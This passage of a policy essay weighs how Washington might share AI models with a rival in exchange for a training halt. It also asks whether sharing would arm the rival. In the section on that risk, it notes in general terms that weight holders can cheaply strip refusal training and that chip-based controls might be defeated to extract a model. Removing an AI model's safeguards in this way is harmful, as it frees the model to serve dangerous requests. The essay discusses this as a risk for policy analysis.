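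Narrow models are better candidates for permanent delivery. DeepMind published AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, in 2021, and biologists can keep running it even if the next president is hostile to their governments. A model that reads medical scans or forecasts floods keeps much of its value without updates, and experts can test it more thoroughly than a general model. Some narrow models are still dangerous, particularly in biology. A rival would probably not stop its own general-purpose programme in return for medical software, though it might agree to a shorter or partial halt.

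Washington could also combine these forms of delivery. It could provide narrow models and older weights permanently, somewhat newer models on chips with two-year licences, and the newest models over a connection that it could close at any time. If a later president cancelled the deal, the rival would lose the newest models immediately but would still have working systems while it rebuilt its own programme. The rival could also work out in advance exactly what it would keep.

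### Would sharing arm the rival?

Many American legislators would reject all of this. Senator Banks's office reports that the top priority for members of both parties has been bills to deny China AI chips and the equipment to make them. The Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* cites a March 2026 case in which prosecutors accused three people of plotting to send 600 restricted Nvidia chips to China, and argues that smuggling helps China catch up. People who consider 600 smuggled chips a threat are unlikely to want to send China far more of them legally, whatever it promises in return.

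Their concern has some historical support. In the 1950s, Canada supplied India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use. India used that reactor to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. The suppliers could stop future help but could not take back what they had already delivered.

Sharing weights would carry a similar risk. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests. Controlled deployment is meant to prevent this, but it would put the chips in the hands of a government with excellent engineers and years to attack them. Aarne and Petrie note that a state would need to tamper with many chips to train a forbidden model in secret, but might be able to extract an existing model by defeating just one. The chips also cannot detect whether an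 owner searching for software flaws plans to repair them or exploit them.

The opposing argument is that sharing should be compared with what the rival would do otherwise. Patell and Guest answer a similar objection to their own proposals by saying that restraint is meant to benefit the United States, because it makes a preventive war less likely. They add that during the Cold War, Washington sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability even when that reduced its ability to win a war. A rival that received last year's weights but had stopped training could be less dangerous than one training its own models as fast as it could, with whatever safeguards it chose.

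This argument depends on whether inspectors can confirm the halt. If the rival accepted American weights and kept training in a hidden data centre, it would have gained a stronger starting point and lost nothing. Most of the verification methods that Scher and Thiergart surveyed need years of further work. Governments could begin physical inspections at once, but these require more access than Washington or Beijing has offered. Until inspectors have that access, even a president who wanted the bargain would have good reason to deliver narrow models first and keep the strongest general ones on American computers.
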